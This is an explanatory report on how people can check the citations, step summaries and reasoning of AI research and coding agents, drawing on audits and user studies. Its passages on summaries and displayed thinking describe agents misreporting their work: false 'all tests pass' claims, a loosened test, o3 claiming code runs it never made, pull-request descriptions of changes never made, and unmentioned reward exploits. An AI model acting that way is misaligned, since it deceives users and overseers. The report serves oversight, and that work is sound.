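Readers can learn little about the evidence from a long list of visited pages. United Nations University's *Deep Research Revolutionizing Information Synthesis with AI* describes a test in which Perplexity was asked a question about AI models, with the search limited to scholarly papers. It scanned 120 academic websites and cited eight sources, none of them relevant to the question.

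A shared copy of the report may also leave out the activity record. OpenAI offers downloads in Markdown, Word and PDF, but describes the activity history as part of the on-screen view. A colleague who receives the PDF may therefore be able to check the citations but not the search. When Gemini exports a report to Google Docs, it lists the citations in a works-cited section, according to McHugh-Johnson (2025).

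### How often citations support the text

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions, 168 from a website about contested issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The researchers split each answer into statements and downloaded the sources it listed. A model, GPT-5 by default, then judged whether each source supported each statement.

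From these judgments they calculated several measures. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a source supporting the statement. A separate measure counts relevant statements that none of the listed sources support. For the contested issues, an answer counted as one-sided if it lacked arguments for or against. These are the results for the research modes as of 27 August 2025:

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers |
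|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

Checking the links is not enough, because a reader who only follows them will miss statements without a citation. Nearly three quarters of You.com's citations were accurate, but about the same share of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Citation accuracy is measured only on statements that have a citation.

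The one-sided answers are a kind of omission. Some of the questions may have contributed by assuming an answer, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. A user who asks whether it can replace them at least doesn't invite a one-sided answer.

These figures need some caution. The judge's ratings of whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.62 on 100 checks). Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's results table but 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile, because its average answer had about three or four accurate citations, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge rated irrelevant.

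In a newer audit, Onweller and colleagues tested whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts. They ran 14 models on 130 questions in their own research agent, so the results describe the models and not the vendors' products. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opening a link and finding a page on the right topic is therefore not enough to verify a claim.

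When the researchers raised the limit on the agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately. The test may exaggerate the fall, though, because it compared each claim with one cited page at a time. If a sentence correctly combines facts from two pages, neither page supports all of it, and such sentences may be more common after a longer search. Even so, a large number of searches or sources is no reason to trust a report more.

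The audits found different error rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a test based on questions from Perplexity users, in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The questions, systems and scoring rules differ, so none of these figures gives the chance of an error in a particular report. They suggest, though, that a report with dozens of citations probably contains some bad ones.

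### Where citation errors come from

A bad citation doesn't always mean the claim is false. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. In systems like these, one agent condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed text, and a main agent assembles the report. The paper compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received.

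In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were claims its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note without one. In the invoicing example, the main agent could have A's price page in its notes but cite a blog post instead. The price might be right, but the reader couldn't quickly confirm it.

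The notes were often unreliable too. The agent that wrote them in AI-Q made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences, while extracts copied word for word from a page had problems in 3.8%. Reading the agent's notes in an activity panel is therefore a poor substitute for reading the page itself. These figures come from 20 research tasks and were judged by a model, which agreed with people on 76% of 50 sentences.

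Hirsch and colleagues then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of notes. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%. The gain is modest, so readers still have to check claims against the cited sources.

### HANSEL: showing the pages an answer rests on

All these audits start from the citations, so they can miss a fault in the search itself. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent applies the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park, a different city. Its answer can match the listing exactly and still be wrong. To notice the fault, the user has to see the search settings, which may not appear when they open a link to the site.

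*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) uses this example to explain a prototype for checking web agents. To measure how much of a run a person needs to see, two researchers first labelled every step in 96 runs from two sets of web tasks. A step counted as evidence if it contained a fact used in the answer or showed how the agent found that fact, such as a search term, a filter or a sort order. The researchers did not count scrolling, failed attempts, blocked pages or abandoned plans as evidence.

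Only 297 of the 1,177 steps, or 25%, were evidence steps. An average run had 12 steps, about three of them evidence steps. The agents visited 497 pages, and 211 of those contained evidence.

The share of evidence steps could differ for a long report with many separate claims. It also depends on the definition, which counts only steps that led to the answer the agent gave. If an agent hits a login screen at an official price list and uses a blog instead, the blocked page is not an evidence step, but someone looking for omissions would want to know about it.

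HANSEL selects the evidence in four stages:

1. A program converts the log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. A model (GPT-5.4) receives the question, the answer and this list. It selects the pages that the answer rests on and the relevant text or settings on each page.
3. The program opens those pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's clicks, filters and scrolling to restore what the agent saw.
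4. It highlights the evidence in red. The user can view the pages side by side or one at a time, and can change a setting on the page.

In the apartment example, the user sees the wrong city highlighted, corrects it, and keeps the student filter and the sort order.

HANSEL selected 227 pages. According to the researchers' own labels, 80.2% of those pages contained evidence (precision), and HANSEL found 86.3% of the 211 pages that contained evidence (recall). It therefore selected about 45 unnecessary pages and missed about 29 that mattered. Missed pages are worse than unnecessary ones, which waste a little time, because the user may not know there is anything else to look for.

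The highlights can also be wrong. Annotators accepted 446 of 532 (84%). In some of the other 86, the model had presented its own reasoning as text from the page.

### What 14 people did with it

Zhang and colleagues then asked 14 people to check eight answers each, four of them wrong. Each person used HANSEL for half the tasks and an ordinary chat display with source links for the rest. They had five minutes per task to accept the agent's answer or correct it. Both displays included the full list of the agent's steps, so the study did not compare showing the steps with hiding them.

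| | HANSEL | Source links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correctly completed checks | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving is clear, and it was almost the same when the researchers included checks that ended in a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people found the right answer in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with source links.

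People used the list of steps more when they had to reconstruct what the agent did than when the relevant page was already open. With source links, they often switched between the list and a browser, using the list as instructions for redoing the agent's work. One person repeated the sorting and filtering step by step. With HANSEL, most people went straight to the restored pages. In the checks that ended correctly, 5 of 249 recorded moves led to the list with HANSEL, compared with 33 of 272 with source links. Participants rated the list 3.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the highlights 4.8.

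A display that makes checking quicker can also make people think they have checked more thoroughly than they have. People using HANSEL were more confident overall, but they submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the agent had made a mistake. Some checked that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted its answer without looking closely at whether those steps were right.

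The study was small. A researcher watched the participants and had told them to submit the correct answer, which encouraged careful work. Each task also had one right answer, which most research reports don't have. A later section compares HANSEL's approach with experiments on Magentic-UI, an agent that people can watch and steer while it works.

HANSEL can also show when evidence is missing. In one run, an agent had to name the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was "answering using domain knowledge". Because the answer didn't come from a page the agent visited, HANSEL has nothing to display, and the empty screen gives the user a reason to check the answer.

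### How to check a report

None of the vendors' help pages describes anything like HANSEL, so the reader has to find and restore the evidence by hand. The procedure below limits that work to the most important parts of a report.

1. **Pick the claims that carry the conclusion.** These are the claims that would change the recommendation if they were wrong. The invoicing report has three: A's price, B's price, and A's handling of British dates. Checking these is more useful than opening a random sample of links. If each citation had an 80% chance of supporting its claim, independently of the others, all three would hold up only about half the time.

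2. **Open the passage.** Search the page for the figure or an unusual word from the claim, and read the text around it for dates and conditions. This is how the reader learns that A's £6 price lasts one year. If the claim has no citation, ask the agent for the source and the exact sentence, then find that sentence on the page. Some pages won't open. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, this happened with about 15% of web addresses. Look for the same fact elsewhere, or treat the claim as unconfirmed.

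3. **Repeat one search.** Choose the search that decided which options the agent considered, because a mistake there affects everything after it. Look for the search terms in the activity history or thinking panel, and use the same filters, location and sort order. If the terms aren't visible, write a new search from the question. For the invoicing report, this could reveal a cheaper Service C that the agent never compared.

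4. **Look for what the agent did not search.** Before opening the activity panel, write down two or three things that a knowledgeable colleague would have looked up, such as set-up fees, contract length and customers' complaints. Then look for them in the plan, the activity history and the sources. Search directly for anything missing, and for evidence against the conclusion. Here, a search for "Service A set-up fee" would find the £2,000 charge and reverse the recommendation.

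## Whether a summary of the steps can be trusted

Readers need an accurate account of what a research agent searched for to find out what it missed. Most products give part of that account as step summaries. How reliable a summary is depends mainly on whether it comes from a program that counts logged events, a second model that describes the log, or the agent itself, though all three kinds can look alike on screen.

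The lines below are invented, but each could describe the invoice run.

| Writer | What it works from | Line on the screen | What the line leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Logged events | "Edited 2 files, ran 7 commands" | One of the two files is a test |
| A second model | Some or all of the transcript | "Updating importer tests" | The updated test accepts any date |
| The agent | The history in its context window | "All tests pass" | The full suite never ran on the final code |

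The count and the label are true, and only the agent's claim lacks support. But a user who relied on any of these lines would accept the faulty repair.

### Counts written by a program

A program that adds up logged events rarely gets the total wrong, but it can't explain what the events meant. Course slides from UT Austin compare two kinds of notes on a coding session. A script writes the first in milliseconds and records only what is visible from the shell. A model takes about a minute to write the second, which covers the status of the work, the next step and the risks. Only the model's note can explain why the agent abandoned a plan, though that explanation may be wrong.

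Counts also leave out anything the developers didn't set them to include. Anthropic changed the activity summary in Claude Code's focus view to list subagents launched during a turn, which suggests that the summary previously left them out. Anthropic also says that until 3 November 2026, the main view showed nothing when the automatic permission check produced no answer for a subagent's tool call.

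A single record can also mix a program's figures with a model's claims. Pearce explains in *Inside the subagent trace file* that when Claude Code delegates work to a subagent, the main session stores the subagent's running time, token total, number of calls per tool and final summary. The steps go into a separate file. The numbers are reliable, but they don't make the summary more reliable.

Headings can also mislead. Claude Code has a screen that lists a user's background sessions, and according to Anthropic's *Agent view*, its "Completed" group includes failed and stopped sessions as well as finished ones. An icon on each row shows that session's actual state.

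A status that looks as if a program generated it is sometimes the agent's own claim. Slack lets coding agents open a channel for each task, with an indicator for working, waiting or done. According to Slack's *A Code Channel Is Just a Channel*, the agent can archive the channel with a summary and also sets the indicator, so "done" means that the agent has reported finishing.

### Labels written by a second model

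In agent view, the text in a session's row can come from two sources. While the session is working, the row shows text from the session's recent output and updates at most every 15 seconds. A small Haiku-class model writes a new summary when a turn ends and every few minutes during a long turn. Anthropic doesn't describe any label that shows the user which source the text came from.

The second model reads what the agent wrote, so it isn't an independent check. If the agent wrongly reports in its last message that all tests pass, an accurate summary repeats the mistake. The second model may also have no way to check the agent's claims. In *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's source, the model that summarises a subagent's work receives the conversation but can't use any tools, so it can't open a file or rerun a test.

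Instructions to the second model can distort the emphasis of a summary. In *ai-agent 0.88.0*, a third-party translation of the same code, they call for three to five words about the latest action, including the name of the file or function. This is useful because a label such as "Reading date_format.py" identifies the target. But the instructions also include the previous label and require the model to write something new. If a subagent keeps running the same failing test for five minutes, this encourages a series of different labels, and the user may think the subagent is making progress when it isn't. Anthropic may have changed these instructions since.

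Longer summaries leave more room for mistakes, as with the unreliable notes Hirsch and colleagues found in a research agent. When a summary affects a decision, the original is worth opening.

### What the agent reports about its own work

An agent's report can be false even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, which shows a text log of the agent's actions beside a live browser. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

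The log was convincing because it matched the order, so someone reading it to see whether the agent understood the task would find nothing wrong. To see whether the agent carried out the task, they would need to check the cart.

In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. The model defended the claim when questioned, and in one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that one cause could be that the model no longer had its reasoning from earlier turns, so it couldn't look up how it had reached an answer.

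GPT-5 did better than o3 on OpenAI's own tests of deception. In August 2025, the company reported that 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's, in conversations chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. On a test of deception in coding, the rates were 16.5% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3. These figures cover more than false claims of completed work, and OpenAI has released several models since. The results show that the rate can fall a lot but depends heavily on the task, so a low average in ordinary chat is weak evidence of how a coding agent will behave when it can't get a test to pass.

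Agents can also leave things out because the program never gave them the information, or later removed it:

- **A stopped command.** If a user moves a Claude Code session to the background while a shell command is running, the program may stop the command. Anthropic warns that Claude then has no record that the command started and may run it again. If the command was halfway through updating a database, the closing message could describe one clean update.
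- **Long output.** According to @IT's *なぜ「Claude Code」で想定外のコストになるのか* (2026), Claude Code saves command output of more than 30,000 characters to a file and leaves only a preview in the conversation. Unless the agent opens the file, its report can miss a warning outside the preview.
- **Lost reasoning.** thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, describes a bug that removed older thinking from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April 2026. On 4 November, however, Anthropic noted that Claude Code can again drop earlier thinking when a user resumes certain older conversations.

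When a user asks the agent "Why did you choose that module?", it may produce a new explanation instead of reporting its original reason. The explanation can still be useful if it points to something the user can check, such as an import statement.

A summary can also leave out failed attempts even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent tries three repairs, undoes the first two and describes only the last. A user who just wants working code may not mind. But if the failed repairs each broke a different customer's invoices, a reviewer would want to test those cases before accepting the third. Such omissions matter most in Claude Code's focus view.

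### Pull-request descriptions

When an agent opens a pull request, its report becomes the description that colleagues read before the diff. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched 23,247 pull requests from five agents for descriptions that didn't match the code. They labelled 974 by hand and found 406 with serious mismatches, or 1.7% of the full set. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the agent had not made.

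Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the others. The mismatched pull requests that projects did merge took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. This doesn't prove that reviewers noticed the false descriptions, because an agent that misdescribes its work may also have written worse code.

The 1.7% figure is reassuring only about descriptions that clearly conflict with the diff. In the invoice run, the description "Fix date parsing and update the importer test" would match the changed files, but a reviewer reading it would not learn that the test had become useless. A description can also match the diff perfectly but make a false claim about the tests.

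### Displayed thinking

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic tested this in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

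In another part of the study, models learned to exploit faults in the scoring of their tasks. They did so in nearly every case, but in most of the environments they mentioned the exploit in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Loosening a test is a similar shortcut, so a user shouldn't expect an agent that does it to say so in its reasoning.

Both models are now old, and their percentages don't apply to current models, but the problem remains. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that month, had become harder to monitor. Users often see even less than researchers do, because products such as Claude Code show at most a summary of the reasoning. Information can be lost when the model writes its reasoning and again when that reasoning is summarised.

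Displayed thinking is still worth reading because it may contain an admission, such as the agent's remark about "domain knowledge" in the HANSEL study. If it contains none, the user has learned very little.

### What a status line costs

Summaries written by a model also use tokens. Flamerix AI's *Claude Code burns ~15-20% of your tokens on a 3-word status line* (online by 29 October 2026) includes a script that turns off `agent_summary`, the feature that produces these status lines. Some parts of the claim in its title are better supported than others.

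| Claim | Evidence | How far confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes progress lines for subagents | Anthropic's changelog mentions "subagent progress summaries" | Confirmed |
| Each line takes a request with the subagent's whole conversation, about every 30 seconds | The unofficial source copy and its translation | Likely for the version copied |
| The lines use 15–20% of tokens | Flamerix AI's own figure | Plausible, but not confirmed |

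The percentage is plausible because every request includes the entire conversation so far, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains. If a subagent makes five requests in 30 seconds, the status line adds a sixth request of about the same length, which accounts for about 17% of the tokens. If the subagent makes a request only every 15 seconds, the share rises to a third. The share falls when the main agent does most of the work, since these lines describe only subagents.

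The share of the bill is usually smaller. The service caches recently processed text, and @IT reports that reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Adding new text to the cache costs up to twice the input price, and output costs about five times as much as input.

In an invented example, a conversation has 60,000 tokens, and each of the subagent's own requests adds 1,000 tokens of new input and 400 of output. Measured in ordinary input tokens, each request costs 6,000 for the cached conversation, 2,000 for the new input and 2,000 for the output, or 10,000 in all. Five requests cost 50,000, and the status line adds about 6,000, roughly 11% of the total. If the cache has expired, the status line costs at least 60,000, more than the five requests together.

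The closest Anthropic has come to responding is a changelog entry of 4 November. If the cache has expired, a progress summary can now wait up to five minutes for the subagent's pending response. This change applies on some cloud services or when the user has turned off telemetry. Presumably, the summary can then use the cache once the response has refilled it. Anthropic doesn't mention Flamerix AI in the entry or give a figure for token use.

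The word "resend" is also out of date. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic prueba hilos de mensajes para acelerar agentes de larga duración*, most Claude Code users now have a feature that sends only new messages with each request. Claude still processes the full history, so the token count and the price stay the same. Flamerix AI's figure also doesn't apply to the rows in agent view, because a smaller model writes them, and does so much less often.

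To show a single current action, a program could print "Read importer/date_format.py" straight from the log, using no tokens and with no risk of naming the wrong file. Using a model makes more sense when many steps have to be condensed into a sentence.

### How to read a summary

1. **Find out who wrote it.** Fixed wording with a number usually comes from a program, and a sentence that varies from run to run usually comes from a model. If the product's documentation doesn't settle the question, treat the line as the agent's own claim.

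2. **Follow it to the logged event.** Open the call behind the line and check its target, its result and its place in the run. If the line has no link, search the transcript for the file or command it mentions.

3. **Decide which single event would prove it false.** Do this before reading the agent's explanation, then look for that event.

| Claim | What would prove it false or unsupported |
|---|---|
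| "All tests pass" | A failure when the user runs the full suite again |
| "Added three items to the cart" | A cart with two items |
| "Checked the current date module" | No call that opens `date_formats.py` |
| "Only changed the importer" | Another file in the diff, or a command that changed something elsewhere |

Users can also ask the agent for better evidence. Ball writes in *Joy & Curiosity #105* that his team at Amp, which makes a coding agent, asks agents for "irrefutable proof" and considers this one of its most important changes in practice. The agent chooses what to present as proof, so the request should specify what evidence the user wants. For the invoice repair, the user could ask for a full test run on the final code with the original assertion restored, and then open the output.

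## Step lists, summaries or checklists: which lets people find errors

People may find an error with one accurate display of an agent's run and miss it with another. Few experiments have compared displays to see which helps people find errors. The most direct evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with agents. They used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research agent, which browses the web, runs code and handles files. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a cart when the cart held two.

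The researchers first watched people use the existing display, then mocked up three shorter ones. They combined the most promising parts into a new interface and compared it with the original.

### The ordinary step list

Magentic-UI lists the steps of its plan with the agent's actions under each one. When a user collapses a step, a summary of its actions remains. A second panel shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

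Participants ran three tasks at once, as people do when they turn to something else while an agent works. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or ask for changes, so the results below reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

| Task | Wrong final results | What typically went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 1 of 9 | One side dish never reached the cart |
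| Save a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll to the site's appetizer section |
| Work out what a family saves with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three people noticed, but none reached the right figure. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

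Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, plans and screenshots were long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Several looked mainly at the final result and opened the trace only if the result seemed wrong. Checking only the result can catch an absurd total but can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks as plausible as a real one. Even when one participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, they decided to trust it anyway.

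This study tested only the step list, so it can't show that the step list caused people to miss the errors. People handling three slow runs at once might have missed them with any layout.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

In the second study, participants imagined that they had given Magentic-UI a task and come back to a finished run. They had to decide whether its answer was correct, and could also reply that they didn't have enough information. The researchers wrote three kinds of display by hand:

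- The **flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes joined in order. Clicking some of the boxes opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted.
- The **cited summary** explained the answer in a short text. Underlined phrases opened the screenshots that supported them.
- The **checklist** had two parts. The requirements were conditions that a correct answer had to meet, each with a box that was ticked or empty. The assumptions were choices the agent had made that could change the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

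The full Magentic-UI trace was available beside all three displays. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time, wrong answers | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 seconds | 391 seconds |
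| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 seconds | 525 seconds |

People were most accurate with the checklist but took the longest overall. They opened the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary, which may explain some of the extra time. The measured times include thinking aloud and typing reasons, so they overstate how long a check would take at work.

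The differences in accuracy are less reliable than they look. The flowchart and the checklist differ by six judgements, and each wrong answer received about 12. If one of the flowchart's two wrong answers was harder to spot, that alone could explain the gap. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may make errors that are harder to see.

People's preferences don't establish which display best helps them find errors. On average, they liked the checklist best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first because of its detail. Individual rankings also varied. Every display was ranked first by someone and last by someone else, except that nobody ranked the flowchart first for checking.

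### Why a sensible process persuades people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that showing the overall process encourages overreliance, because an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. A flowchart makes the plan easy to see, but users have to click to see the faulty step.

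A flowchart of the invoice run would not show that the agent had read a retired module or that its new assertion accepts any date. It would show only four steps: find the date code, repair the importer, update the test and run the tests. These would look reassuring because a careful programmer might take the same steps.

Evidence can persuade people in a similar way. Four participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material, and some believed they had checked everything when they hadn't opened all the screenshots. This is a particular risk with the cited summary, which shows little besides evidence for the agent's answer. One participant pointed out that citations lead readers along the path the agent took and don't show what other sources would have said.

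But people also needed to see the agent's steps. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for the task's requirement that a reviewer have a child. Another, using the checklist, found that the "context is very torn apart" and went back to the whole trace. A requirement such as "the ticket is for a Friday" is hard to judge without knowing where the agent looked for tickets and which date it entered.

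One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays suggested more confidence than the run justified. Participants also praised the checklist for showing the agent's assumptions. These matter because an agent tends to make whichever choice is easiest. Magentic-UI assumed that the user was a Washington resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, whose website lists all the prices on one page. It assumed that the user was not a resident at the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to see their price.

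### A checklist linked to the steps

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the run didn't show whether it was met. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. The interface also had a short cited summary and links to the websites.

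Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a close copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks were paired with each, which avoids the main weakness of the second study. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. The agent ran on GPT-5.

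The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary variation between individual results:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new interface and the ordinary trace, *s* is the standard deviation within the two groups combined, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67, and multiplying that by a *J* of about 0.97 gives a *g* of −0.65. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The overall figures use a variant of the formula for paired measurements.

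| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people caught a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
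| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, about 54%, with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but not with the checklist. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit rule, the checklist may have reduced the effort of a check, but it did not raise the chance of finding an error.

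The time saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero. Of the paper's nine effects, only the rise in confidence when people missed an error has an interval that excludes zero, and only barely. The intervals for these subsets also treat the judgements as independent, although one person could make several. Still, the study of HANSEL also found quicker checks, higher confidence and no clear gain in accuracy, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance.

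The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met it, even if this was untrue. The tick therefore repeated the agent's claim in a form that looked like an independent check. In the invoice run, the agent's report that "All tests pass" would be enough to get a green tick.

Participants' habits limited how much the checklist could help. Nine of the 12 checked parts of the task that had a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and sometimes missed an error elsewhere. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, but a list of requirements doesn't show how much of the web the agent left out. Many participants also redid the task in their own browser. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, and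 people with less time would probably redo tasks less often.

The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, but a real product would need a model to write them for each run, and the model might omit the requirement that matters. A checklist for the invoice run would reveal the loosened test only if it included an item like "the test still rejects 4 March".

### When a graph of the run helps

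A later experiment got much better results with a display like the flowchart. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Flow, a program that turns a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, and each line shows data passing from one operation to the next. The user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or rerun the operation.

Twenty regular agent users reviewed runs in 23 sessions with the graph and 23 without it. They correctly judged that the task had not succeeded in 15 of the sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of those without it (30%).

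| Task | Fault | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the groups for Slack and Google Sheets | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organise a list of books | The prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Screen job applicants | The agent took a fictional place to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

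The graph helped most when the fault changed the graph's shape. In the book task, one participant reasoned, "we are missing the third sheet. There should be a third branch." The graph helped least in the job applicant task, where the steps were in the right order but the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from a CV. The duplicate review task fell in between, because the graph lacked a line from the old reviews to the filter but most people didn't notice.

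These results conflict less with the flowchart's poor result than they appear to from the headline figures, partly because the studies compared graphs with different alternatives. Without the graph, Wu and colleagues' participants had a chat window with the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output. The Magentic-UI study compared the flowchart with two other summaries, and the full trace was available beside all three. A graph can be much better than a bare progress list and still be worse than a checklist. Participants could also open the data itself from Trace2Flow's boxes. Some Magentic-UI tasks, such as finding a price on a web page, can fail without changing the structure of the process.

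The way people used the graph fits the Magentic-UI findings well. People who looked only at the output judged it correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the graph did so in 0 of 2. Those who looked at both but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8 sessions, while those who compared different sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output, were right in 17 of 23. People chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have been better at the task anyway. But the pattern suggests that a graph helps most when it leads the reader to check another source.

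The 65% is hard to interpret because every run that participants reviewed contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether the graph also made people reject good work. A model also generated the graphs, using a process that the researchers had refined on the same tasks they used in the study.

Such a graph would make some of the three faults in the invoice run easier to see than others. A line from `date_format.py` to the repair would show which module the agent relied on, but not whether that module was retired or current. The loosened assertion would be hidden inside one of the graph's boxes. Only the last fault concerns the order of events, and the graph would reveal it if it showed that the full test run came before the final edit.

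### Formats for checking a model's reasoning

Some experiments on single answers change only the format of the reasoning, so they compare formats more cleanly than studies of agents usually do. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to name the faulty step in any solution that was wrong.

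| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step correctly named | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text with coloured values | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of values and operations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

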